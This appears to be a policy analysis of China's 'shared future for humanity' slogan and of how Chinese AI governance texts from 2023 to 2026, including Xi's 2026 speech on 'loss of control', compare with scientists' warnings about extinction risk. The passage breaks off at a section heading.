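# China's "shared future for humanity" language and the framing of AI as a risk to all humanity

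## What the Chinese slogan means and what the scientists warned

A "community with a shared future for humanity" (人类命运共同体) is the Chinese government's slogan for its vision of world order. Since 2023 Chinese leaders have applied the slogan's vocabulary to artificial intelligence, notably in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, and in the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. They say that AI governance bears on the fate of all humanity. Over the same years, AI researchers in several countries, including China, have warned that advanced AI could escape human control and even cause human extinction.

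The two claims sound alike but may not mean the same thing. A government that believes AI could kill everyone has a reason to accept limits on its own programmes as well as its rivals', since a catastrophe on that scale would not stop at a border. That reason does not apply if a government talks of humanity's fate but means fair access to technology or resistance to American dominance. Officials may also mean a mixture of these.

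### From Taiwan to the constitution

The Communist Party first applied the phrase to Taiwan. According to Beijing Review, a state-run magazine, it entered the official vocabulary at the 2007 Party congress, where it referred to the common destiny of the island and the mainland. In September 2011 the government applied it to relations with other countries in a white paper. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, used it in both senses in his report to the November 2012 congress, according to *community of common destiny for mankind*, an entry in the guide to Party language by the China Media Project, a research group. In the passage on international relations, which concerns "win-win cooperation", Hu said that a country pursuing its own interests should allow for the legitimate concerns of others, and that its growth should help theirs.

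Xi used the phrase abroad within days of becoming president. Speaking in Moscow on 23 March 2013, he conveyed interdependence by describing people as inhabitants of one global village, each with "a little bit of others" in them, in the wording of People's Daily's *Build community with shared future, create better world* (2023). But Qian, who studies the Party's political vocabulary, found that the phrase had no special weight in 2013 and 2014.

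The slogan rose to prominence with two speeches Xi gave at the United Nations. He presented the idea to the General Assembly in New York on 28 September 2015, and in January 2017 he devoted a whole address to it at the UN's Geneva office. In Geneva he listed its aims as lasting peace, common security, shared prosperity, openness between civilisations and a clean environment. He also called nuclear weapons a sword of Damocles over mankind and said states should eventually destroy them all. So Xi has used the slogan in speaking of a danger to the whole species, though briefly, in a speech mostly about how states should deal with one another. In March 2018 the National People's Congress wrote the slogan into the preamble of the state constitution, in the same set of amendments that abolished presidential term limits.

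The slogan's standing has grown since. Foreign minister Wang (2025), in *Striving for the Building of a Community With a Shared Future*, calls it the "noble goal" of Chinese diplomacy. *Decoding China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) compares the Party's recommendations for the plan with the full outline that followed five months later, and lists the slogan's promotion as one of three major changes. The institute infers that the leadership's thinking shifted, because the recommendations had come from the Party's Central Committee itself.

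Early English versions of the slogan used "common destiny", which is closer to the Chinese because *mingyun* (命运) means fate. The official translation later became the softer "shared future". Since the Chinese slogan contains the word "fate" whether or not a text mentions danger, the word's appearance in a text on AI is weak evidence of alarm.

### What the vision contains

The Lowy Institute's *Mixed report card*, an Australian think tank's study of China at the UN, calls the concept of a "shared future for humanity" "purposely nebulous", but the slogan's contents are fairly stable. Under the slogan, states are the units of the international order and are equal in sovereignty whatever their system of government. They should settle differences by dialogue and form partnerships instead of alliances. All countries should help write international rules, an arrangement Chinese officials describe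 as democracy in international relations.

Two later initiatives made parts of the slogan more specific. In the Global Development Initiative of September 2021, Xi put economic growth ahead of other goals, and Chinese officials have since called development the master key to every problem. The Global Security Initiative of April 2022 is based on common security, non-interference in other states' affairs and opposition to "power politics", a term Chinese diplomats usually use for American conduct.

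Critics think the vision is less equal than it sounds. The Lowy Institute argues that Beijing in practice separates big countries from small ones and expects the small to respect the interests of the big. It also reads the vision as a rejection of universal human rights, since each state may choose the values that fit its national conditions. The Australian Department of Defence funded the project behind that study, and its authors are not neutral about Chinese influence. But the point about human rights follows almost directly from the official doctrine, because a rule of non-interference leaves each government to judge its own record.

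In its June 2026 white paper on global governance, which the state broadcaster CGTN carried in full, the Chinese government blames unilateralism, protectionism and hegemonism for the world's troubles and presents its shared-future vision as the alternative. All three are things that states do to each other. A technology that could harm everybody by accident is a different kind of problem, and the slogan existed for years before anyone in Beijing applied it to a problem of that kind.

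### Why some governments objected

Chinese diplomats have worked to place the phrase in UN documents, where repetition can make one country's wording standard. According to the Lowy Institute, it first appeared in a General Assembly resolution in 2015. It later appeared in texts on subjects as different as African development and weapons in space.

Opposition began with the United States, which in 2018 cast the only vote against a Chinese resolution on "mutually beneficial cooperation" at the Human Rights Council. According to Reuters, the American delegate, Jason Mack, said such "feel good" language helped autocratic states at the expense of people's rights. He added that China wanted to glorify its leader by writing his thoughts into the vocabulary of human rights. The next year, opponents secured a separate vote on the paragraph containing the slogan in a resolution on preventing an arms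 race in space. They lost 114 to 42, with 10 abstentions, according to a UN record on the Convention on Cluster Munitions website.

In June 2020 Britain, the United States, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and India delayed the declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary over the words "our shared vision for a common future". The British charity UNA-UK thought this petty. Its *Statement in response to the UK's position on a resolution* pointed out that similar wording had circulated at the UN since the Brundtland report on sustainable development in 1987, and that Theresa May had used it as prime minister. The opening words of the UN Charter, "We the peoples", themselves came from the American constitution. The Hindu's *UN declaration delayed over climate text* reports that the president of the General Assembly resolved the dispute by replacing the phrase with "the common future of present and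 coming generations".

The argument returned to space weapons in November 2021, when France, Britain and the United States objected that the slogan, however innocuous it sounded, had no bearing on arms control. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN later said it had voted against a similar paragraph because the phrase "is part of a political ideology". India did not object to the Chinese-backed pledge against being the first to place weapons in space, which it called useful.

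China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, replied that the phrase was "a neutral term without any ideological undertone", according to Beijing Review. He said that a few countries with a Cold War mentality would oppose anything Chinese. He told China Daily that nobody had dissented in the first two years. More than 100 countries backed the disputed wording in 2022.

UNA-UK had a fair case about the loose phrase of 2020, but the full slogan is harder to call neutral because China's own foreign minister describes it as the goal of Chinese diplomacy. Still, a large majority of governments voted to keep it, so most apparently find it agreeable or at least harmless. Governments were arguing over who gets to name the UN's purposes, and none of these objections concerned a danger to human survival.

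### What the scientists signed

The other idea is newer and more plainly worded. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The centre, a San Francisco non-profit, released it on 30 May 2023. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

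TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) identified three Chinese experts among the more than 370 people who had signed the statement at its release: Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The centre's own list also includes Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, but no head of a Chinese AI developer.

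In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised a stronger appeal. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The organisers' preamble lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and loss of control to potential human extinction. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, denied that this was a ban in the usual sense. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him as saying that it only requires adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers believe has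 a significant chance of causing human extinction.

The organisers' newsletter, the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, names two prominent Chinese signatories: Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who won the Turing Award (computer science's highest prize), and Peng Zhang, chief executive of the AI company Zhipu (Z.ai abroad). Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* adds Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, who is the Ya-Qin Zhang of 2023.

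The Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) compares eight leading developers, five American or British and three Chinese. Surprisingly, Peng Zhang is the only corporate leader from any of them who signed. Only a few staff members signed from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although the chiefs of all three had signed the 2023 statement. Nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud signed. The signatures are personal and don't bind any company or ministry, but they show that the warning is not purely Western.

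In a People's Daily interview, published in English as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi said that if a system's goals differed slightly from human values, its abilities would magnify that small error until the result was catastrophic. Developers now steer their models largely by rewarding answers that people approve of, and Zeng expects this method to fail on a system more intelligent than the people judging it. He had gone further in July 2023, when he told the UN Security Council that the risk of AI causing human extinction exists in both the short and the long term. MIRI, an American research institute that works on the same danger, records the remark in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

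If Zeng is right, advanced AI that nobody can control would endanger all of humanity, including the country that built it. Winning the race to build it would therefore bring no safety, and even rival states that distrust each other would share an interest in restraint. This argument, the shared-threat framing, depends on the danger being real and threatening every country. A state can consistently reject it if it expects to keep control of its own systems or doubts that superintelligence is coming.

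### How to tell the two apart

Securitization theory, from international relations, addresses claims of this kind. To securitize an issue is to present it as a threat to something's survival in order to justify exceptional measures. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, stress that in this theory security is not an objective condition but the result of a speaker framing something as an existential threat and getting others to accept that framing. The thing said to be in danger is the "referent object". E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction for students, uses terrorism to show why the referent object matters. Politicians often call suicide bombing a global threat, yet some populations have far more to fear from it than others, so a listener should ask whose security is at stake, what threatens it, and who is supposed to provide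 it.

The theory's founders had concentrated on states and similar groups, which easily cast one another as threats. A speaker who invokes all of humanity has more trouble finding an audience. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, asked whether this focus on states had led scholars to overlook what happens on a larger scale. They introduced the term "macrosecuritization" for cases where what is threatened is larger than a state, up to humanity as a whole.

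Speakers' demands depend partly on whose survival they invoke. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, treated humankind as what must be protected and mutual restraint as one means of protecting it. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay that applies his later work to AI, contrasts appeals to national survival, which lead towards power and defence, with appeals to humanity's survival, which often lead to collaboration and limits on sovereignty. Those limits are awkward for Beijing, whose slogan is based on sovereign equality and non-interference. A sovereign state can still bind itself by treaty, as nuclear powers have done, but allowing inspectors into data centres would be harder to reconcile with those principles.

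Four questions to put to any text follow from this:

- Who is threatened? It may be humanity, or it may be a nation, a ruling party or the users of a product.
- By what? The source of danger could be AI that escapes control, people who misuse it, or a rival power that monopolises it.
- How badly? Securitization requires a threat to survival, and much of what governments call AI risk falls well short of that.
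- What restraint follows, and does it bind the speaker too?

The second question needs special care in Chinese, where one word, *anquan* (安全), covers both safety and security. Guo and Zhang measured which terms cluster around it in official documents from 2023 to 2025. The term most closely associated with it was "stability", whereas "safety" was associated with "robustness" in American texts and "health" in European ones. They conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. The choice of documents probably explains part of this result. The most influential terms in the Chinese sample concern generated content and its labelling, which suggests that the sample reflects domestic rules for online services more than diplomacy. The result is still a good reason not to take "AI safety" in a translated speech at face value.

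The fourth question is hard to answer because grave language can lead to quite ordinary policy. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* examined 25 statements from government agencies, technical bodies and the media. It found that some speakers named adversaries to justify extraordinary measures, while others spoke of risks and proposed preventing them through normal regulation.

In *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), Fudan University in Shanghai hopes that "artificial intelligence truly becomes an international public good that benefits all humanity". Xi also appealed to the well-being of all humanity in the 2025 speech where he proposed the organization to Asia-Pacific leaders. Fudan's sentence treats humanity as the beneficiary of AI, and the worst outcome it allows for is that some people go without the benefits, whereas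 the scientists' 2023 sentence on extinction warns that AI could destroy humanity.

| Question | Fudan University, 2026 | Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Future of Life Institute, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is threatened? | No one; humanity benefits | Humanity | Humanity |
| By what? | No threat given | AI, with no mechanism given | Superintelligence |
| How badly? | Not applicable | Extinction | Harms up to extinction |
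| What restraint follows? | None | None specified | A ban until two conditions hold |

The 2023 statement does poorly on the last row because the hundreds of experts who signed it listed AI alongside nuclear war but asked for no specific limits on anyone, including their own companies. So a Chinese official who speaks of danger to humanity without proposing anything specific is doing what many of the scientists did.

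The history of nuclear weapons and climate change is another reason for patience with such texts. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, observe that all attempts to get the two accepted as threats to humanity in this full sense have failed so far. Part of the explanation is that when nuclear weapons were new, people disagreed about whether they were an existential threat at all, according to *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, the summary of a journal article on the bomb. Many of those who raised the alarm were sincere, but restraint on the scale they wanted did not follow. A government's lack of restraint is therefore some evidence about what it believes, but not enough on its own to settle the question.

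The two ideas sometimes come from the same person. In his People's Daily interview, Zeng Yi warned that haste could put human society in an "irreversible and perilous situation", and said that countries with advanced AI had the greater duty to prevent reckless development. He then recommended that the world adopt the ideas of the community with a shared future for humanity and the 2023 Initiative for AI. The danger he described came from his own research field, and he used the official slogan to name the cooperation he wanted.

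## What China's diplomatic texts say about AI risk, 2023 to 2026

From October 2023 to July 2026, the Chinese government issued, sponsored or joined eight main international texts on AI. Only one, a declaration from a British summit, contains the word "catastrophic". The language on risk in China's own texts was fairly strong in 2023, weakened in 2024 and 2025, and became stronger again in July 2026, when Xi spoke of AI and "loss of control".

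### Two texts from the autumn of 2023

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The ministry released the full text two days later. The English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), says that AI brings "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" and that its governance "bears on the future of humanity".

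In the bilingual texts of UNCTAD's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), a Chinese submission to a UN commission on science and technology, the Chinese wording is stronger than the English. It uses the phrase 攸关全人类命运 ("bearing on the fate of all humanity"). The next paragraph uses the "shared future" slogan to describe a goal, saying that AI that benefits humanity would help to build the community with a shared future. Nothing in that sentence suggests that AI endangers the community.

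The eleven proposals that follow are more specific about who might do harm. Officials opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or intervene in other countries' internal affairs, and they wanted joint action against terrorists and criminal groups who misuse it. They also objected to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. All of these dangers come from people or states.

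In the fifth proposal, Beijing calls on developers to make AI more explainable and predictable and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This wording implies that Beijing had considered that AI might escape human control without anyone intending it. But the proposal does not describe what would follow if control failed, and it gives the duty to developers. Beijing's requests to states are vaguer: testing based on risk levels, a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI, and discussions at the UN about an institution to govern the technology. These requests apply equally to China, but there is no way to check whether a country complies.

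Two weeks later China attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England and agreed to a declaration with the European Union and 27 other countries, including the United States. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, says the most capable general-purpose models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It says this harm could come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

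Alignment is safety researchers' term for the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. So the mechanism that worries them appears in an intergovernmental text that China joined. The governments expressed most concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology and did not mention extinction.

The text with the gravest description of the danger committed China to very little. China and the other countries agreed to identify shared risks, support a network of scientific research and write risk-based policies that could differ with "national circumstances". The text gave developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing.

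A country may join a declaration that goes further than what it would write alone. Still, the contrast between two texts only two weeks apart is informative. By November 2023 at the latest, Chinese officials knew the argument that misaligned AI could do catastrophic harm, and they accepted it in a joint declaration. Over the next three years, they did not use the word "catastrophic" in any of the main texts they wrote themselves.

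### Development comes first in 2024

On 1 July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. It had over 140 sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*. The resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024), devotes half a sentence near the beginning to danger. It says that improper or malicious design, development and use of AI systems "could pose potential risks and challenges", hedging the claim with both "could" and "potential".

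Member states used stronger language on other subjects. They called the eradication of poverty the greatest global challenge, a stock phrase in UN development documents, and noted "with concern" that digital divides continue to widen. The people at risk in this resolution are those in developing countries, who might be "further left behind". The resolution does not cover military uses of AI.

A resolution about training and infrastructure can't fairly be expected to say much about catastrophe, and its many sponsors mean the text doesn't reflect China's views alone, but China did choose the subject. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its positive role in the process. He also strongly criticised a rule the US Treasury had just proposed to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, ABC News reported. Chinese officials had similarly combined cooperative language with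 complaints in the 2023 Initiative, and Xi would do so again in 2026.

Three days after the vote, WAIC issued the Shanghai Declaration. The declaration refers to "unprecedented challenges, especially in terms of safety and ethics", and safety is one of its five headings. That section begins with data security and privacy, then covers hacking, disinformation, terrorists and the theft of personal information. These harms are real, but criminals and hostile governments already cause most of them with computers. The declaration comes closest to the control problem when it says that using AI to prevent AI risks should happen "on the basis of human decision-making and supervision".

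The declaration doesn't use the slogan, though its last sentence has a similar phrase, "the common future of mankind". The Chinese version (人类共同的未来) uses the ordinary word for "future" and omits the slogan's words for "fate" and "community".

In September 2024 China followed the UN resolution with a plan for AI capacity building. The plan listed ten actions China was ready to take, such as setting up joint laboratories, holding ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, and working on training data in more languages. Risk came up in the tenth, where China offered to share its practice in testing and regulation and to "jointly address AI risks related to ethics, safety and security".

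### The Action Plan and Li Qiang's speech

On 26 July 2025 Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan*. The English text (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) contains neither the "shared future for humanity" slogan nor the phrase "loss of control". Both are also absent from the Chinese original in China's UN submission, so the translators did not remove them.

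The original text of the Action Plan lacks the 2023 Initiative's demand that AI always remain under human control. It keeps only "controllability", which can refer to several kinds of control. It mentions "unprecedented risks and challenges" without saying what the risks are or who faces them, and is vaguer on both points than the Initiative. Most of its 13 points concern infrastructure, data, energy, industrial uses, technical standards and help for the Global South.

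The plan omits the slogan, but Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, used it when he presented the plan that afternoon, telling delegates that all countries should uphold the vision of a community with a shared future for humanity. He also repeated the Initiative's sentence about the future of humanity. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025), he thanks "all countries for their contributions to its adoption", which suggests that Beijing wanted the plan to pass as a common text. Beijing may have left the slogan out to make the plan easier for others to endorse, since several governments had objected to it in UN documents. This is a guess, but it would also explain why the UN resolution and the Shanghai Declaration omit the slogan.

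Li added back some of what the plan left out. He said that however the technology changes, it must remain "a tool to be harnessed and controlled by humans", according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025). He was cautious about risk in general. The Taipei Times (2025) quotes him as saying that the risks and challenges of AI "have drawn widespread attention", so he acknowledged other people's worry without quite saying that he shared it. He then called for more consensus on how to balance development and security.

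The most specific danger that foreign reporters took from the speech was unequal access to AI. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, as Sobhan (2025), in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*, reported for the German broadcaster DW. The phrase does not appear in Xinhua's English report or in the official summary of the speech, which Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated in full. The summary may have left it out for lack of space. Still, Li chose vivid language to describe a bad outcome in which AI works well but too few people have it.

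### Point 10, measure by measure

The Action Plan covers safety mostly in point 10. Point 9 also asks governments to check the safety of AI in public services regularly, and point 12 proposes platforms on which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. Point 10 has about eight measures. Roughly half of them could reduce catastrophic risk if officials applied them to the most capable models, but the text does not require officials to do so.

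- Risk assessment comes first, together with a "widely recognized safety governance framework". It would bear on catastrophic risk if assessors looked for abilities such as helping someone make a pathogen or evading human oversight. There is no list of risks, so a study of misleading chatbots would count just as well.
- Categorised and tiered management (分类分级管理) means stricter rules for riskier systems. Regulators could put the most capable models in the top tier. They could also sort systems by industry or number of users, and then a dangerous model still inside a laboratory might fall into a low tier or none.
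- A system for testing and evaluating risk is probably the most useful measure of all, because testing is how developers find dangerous abilities before other people do. The drafters left open what the tests should measure and whether a bad result would stop a release.
- Information sharing and emergency response would matter a great deal if a system escaped control, since other countries would need a quick warning. The Chinese term (威胁信息共享) means "threat information sharing", as Geopolitechs translates it. Cybersecurity specialists use that phrase for telling one another about attacks and software flaws, so the drafters may have had hackers in mind.
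- Rules on data security and personal information mainly protect privacy. Tampering with training data can plant hidden behaviour in a model, so they have some bearing on worse dangers, but not much.
- More research, secure development standards and greater interpretability come next. Interpretability is the ability to work out why a model produces what it does. It could help people notice that a model is pursuing something its developers never intended, so it bears directly on loss of control. It also has everyday uses, such as explaining why a bank's system refused a loan.
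- Traceability of AI services would help the authorities find out who was behind a case of misuse, perhaps including a very serious one. It would do little about a system that nobody is directing.
- Open platforms for best practices, and international cooperation in general, would help only as far as the practices themselves did.

The Action Plan uses only the verb "explore" (探索) for tiered management and traceability, the two measures that would restrict companies most. It sets no level of capability at which developers should stop, and it has no provision for one country to inspect another's work. The evening before, according to Geopolitechs, a group of scientists in Shanghai that included Andrew Yao had called for verifiable global red lines for AI development, but the plan contains none.

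Even the title of point 10 differs between English translations. The foreign ministry translates it as "the governance of AI safety", while an unofficial translation, Digital Watch's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), uses "artificial intelligence security governance". Both are correct, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the measures fit either title.

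### Xi's speeches to APEC and in Shanghai

Xi said little about the dangers of AI when he addressed the leaders of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, in South Korea on 1 November 2025. *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future* (Xi, 2025) lists weak growth, a widening development gap, climate change, and food and energy security as challenges, and places AI among the opportunities. Xi said leaders should bear in mind "the well-being of the entire humanity" and make sure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". He did not use "controllable", a word found in most Chinese texts on the subject. The speech was short and focused on economics, so little can be inferred from what he left out.

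Xi's WAIC speech of 17 July 2026 was longer and expressed more concern. On 8 July he had told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", according to *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) by the research firm Trivium China. Trivium judged that his tone had moved from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

In Shanghai, Xi made four observations, the second of which was about risk. In the bilingual text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he called AI "a trusted tool for humanity" and asked governments to take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. He said they should set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, prevent malicious use, and "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end, he added that with AI advancing so fast, governments must "constantly refine measures to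 forestall loss of control".

These are the clearest words on the subject in any of China's own texts. But Xi did not say how much harm a loss of control might do, and he did not mention catastrophe or survival in the speech. He also said that AI should not "erode or undermine the diversity of world civilizations" and that the world should avoid "new historical injustice" towards poorer countries. He gave loss of control less space than help for the Global South.

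At the end of the 2026 paragraph on risk, right after discussing human control, Xi objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He added that no country should put its own security above everyone else's. He named no country, but Chinese officials usually make this complaint about American limits on the sale of chips and other technology. The 2023 Initiative had put the two subjects in separate proposals, with the objection to monopolies and coercive measures in the fourth and human control in the fifth.

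One can read the paragraph as consistent. If AI threatens everyone, a state that thinks only of its own security has misunderstood the problem and should seek common rules before it restricts its rivals. In securitization theory's terms, Xi objected to treating AI as a threat to one nation and spoke instead of control by humanity as a whole.

A government that feared catastrophe and had no treaty to rely on might well keep the most advanced chips from countries whose precautions it distrusted. Xi's principle would count against doing so, but he proposed no agreed limit as a substitute, only early work on a "consensus-based global governance framework". His paragraph therefore contains a fairly specific objection to what Washington does, but only a general hope about what everyone should do.

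Chinese diplomats did not draw attention to the new phrase. The foreign ministry's long summary of the speech, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), keeps the sentence on human control and the objection about national security but omits the sentence on loss of control. The omission may not be significant, since the summary cuts most of Xi's closing remarks. But the ministry would probably have kept the phrase if it had considered it the day's main news.

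| Text | Who is threatened? | By what? | How badly? | What restraint follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Initiative, October 2023 | Humanity, whose "future" is at stake | Misuse, interference, monopolies; AI outside "human control" | "Unpredictable risks" | Developers keep control; states are "prudent" with military AI |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | People in many countries | Misuse; "unintended issues of control" | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Developers test for safety; national policies may differ |
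| UN resolution, 1 July 2024 | Developing countries, "further left behind" | Digital divides; "improper or malicious" design and use | "Potential risks and challenges" | No specific limit; military AI left out |
| Shanghai Declaration, 4 July 2024 | Mostly users and societies | Hacking, disinformation, terrorists, data theft | "Unprecedented challenges" | National laws and testing; industry "self-discipline" |
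| Action Plan, July 2025 | Not stated | "Misuse and abuse"; otherwise not stated | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" | Testing and emergency response; no limit on development |
| Li Qiang, July 2025 | Countries without access | An "exclusive game"; AI not "controlled by humans" | Not stated | A framework still to be agreed |
| Xi at APEC, November 2025 | No one; humanity benefits | No threat given | Not applicable | AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair" |
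| Xi at WAIC, July 2026 | Humanity, cultures, the Global South | "Inherent and secondary risks"; "loss of control" | Not stated | Monitoring and early warning; AI "always under human control" |

Only the Bletchley Declaration comes close to describing the threat to survival that securitization requires, and its word, "catastrophic", falls short of existential. None of the eight texts would oblige China to delay or give up an AI system it wanted to build. The texts differ much more in how they describe the source of danger than in severity or restraint. Uncontrolled AI appears as a source in 2023, is absent from the 2024 texts and the Action Plan, and returns in Li's speech and then, more plainly, in Xi's.

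### What changes in translation

The Chinese originals confirm these findings, but they also show that some apparent changes exist only in English.

| Chinese text | Slogan (人类命运共同体) | "Controllable" (可控) | "Under human control" (人类控制之下) | "Loss of control" (失控) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Initiative | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shanghai Declaration | No | Yes | No | No |
| Action Plan | No | Yes | No | No |
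| Xi at APEC | No | No | No | No |
| Xi at WAIC | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Xi's 2026 demand for human control is not a new commitment, because it repeats a Chinese clause from the 2023 Initiative word for word (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). Only the official English changed slightly, from "always remains" to "is always". Xi did add new language on loss of control.

Other differences come from the translators. In 2023 officials wanted AI to be more "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable", while the Action Plan aims for "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness". The four Chinese terms are the same in both, so the apparent shift from security to safety happened only in English. The translation of a standard formula that gives development and *anquan* equal weight (发展和安全并重) also changed. The 2023 translation was literal, "equal emphasis on development and security", but the English version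 of Xi's 2026 speech renders the formula as "China lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". This omits the equal weight and makes Xi sound more cautious in English than in Chinese.

Translation can also weaken the Chinese, as when "fate of all humanity" becomes "future of humanity". Xi's sentence on loss of control also loses some of its force in English. In Chinese, he used the construction 越是……越要 ("the more … the more must") to say that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures against loss of control. He explicitly tied the need for precautions to the pace of the technology, which is close to how safety researchers argue, but he did not draw their further conclusion that the pace itself might have to slow.

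The "shared future for humanity" slogan is absent from Xi's 2026 speech in both Chinese and English. He spoke of humanity's common values, humanity's collective wisdom and a brighter future for humanity, but not of a shared fate. The speech was his own, so the wish to make a text acceptable to other governments doesn't easily explain the omission. The slogan and the concern about control can appear separately. The Initiative has both and the Action Plan has neither, but Xi's strongest passage on control comes in this speech, which lacks the slogan. Counting appearances of the slogan would therefore be a poor way to measure Beijing's worry about AI.

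### What Xi may have meant by "loss of control"

Rebecca Arcesati, who heads science and technology research at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, has given a careful reading of Xi's terms. It appears in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. She begins with "controllability", which she calls a constant theme of Chinese AI policy with no fixed meaning. Chinese officials who say that AI must be controllable may mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

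"Loss of control" is more specific, and Arcesati thinks it most likely refers to AI systems going wrong. Xi had mentioned it at a Party study session in January 2026, but about future technologies in general. The Shanghai speech is his first known use of it for AI in particular. His choice to say it in public is notable because his fullest remarks on AI had until then reached outsiders only as summaries.

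Arcesati finds a second clue in the phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Inherent risks arise within AI systems, while secondary risks come from how people use them and from their effects on society. By separating the two, Xi may have been acknowledging that a model can have dangerous flaws in its design, whatever its users intend. She says the wording could point to a growing worry that AI systems will behave unpredictably.

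She does not conclude that Xi shares the researchers' fear, because she thinks neither the speech nor other signals from Beijing make it clear that China's leaders are concerned about alignment as the international AI safety community understands it. Her main evidence is an essay that the Party's leading theory journal published the day before the speech. Taken at face value, the essay suggests a wider idea of human control, which includes preserving people's own judgement and power in an age of AI. People could lose control in this sense by handing over too many decisions to machines that work as designed. International debates, especially Western ones, focus instead on superintelligence and the danger to human existence.

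The speech itself supports her doubt. "Inherent risk" is a wide category, and a model that invents facts or repeats a bias in its training data has an inherent flaw without being out of control. The passage that sounds most like alignment comes under a different heading. In his third observation, on exchange between civilisations, Xi said that people must "shape the values of AI with humanity's common values". "Humanity's common values" is an official Chinese expression, and the 2023 Initiative lists them as peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. The aim is for AI to respect a diplomatic list of principles and the differences between cultures. Safety researchers also want AI to have the right values, but the speech does not address their problem, which is whether engineers can reliably give a very capable system any values at all.

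Xi's sentence about loss of control, however, is hard to explain by politics alone. He linked it to the speed of technical progress, and neither censorship nor reliance on foreign chips would naturally explain that link. Arcesati's first reading, AI systems that go wrong, fits the sentence best, but it leaves open whether Xi meant a faulty robot, a swarm of badly supervised software agents or something that could threaten the human species.

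Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, put more weight on where the words appeared. She wrote in the same DigiChina collection that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it only briefly. The order of points in the texts partly supports this. Human control was fifth of 11 proposals in 2023, safety governance was tenth of 13 points in 2025, and risk was second of four observations in 2026. Lu links the change to the progress of Chinese models. She argues that officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant while Chinese models lagged, but now that the models are approaching the frontier, a country that wants to lead has to engage with the fears of others. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

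Both analysts would judge the language by the actions that follow it. Arcesati would watch whether Xi's speech leads to faster technical research on safety or only to tighter regulation of the industry.

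## How scientists' warnings reach Chinese officials

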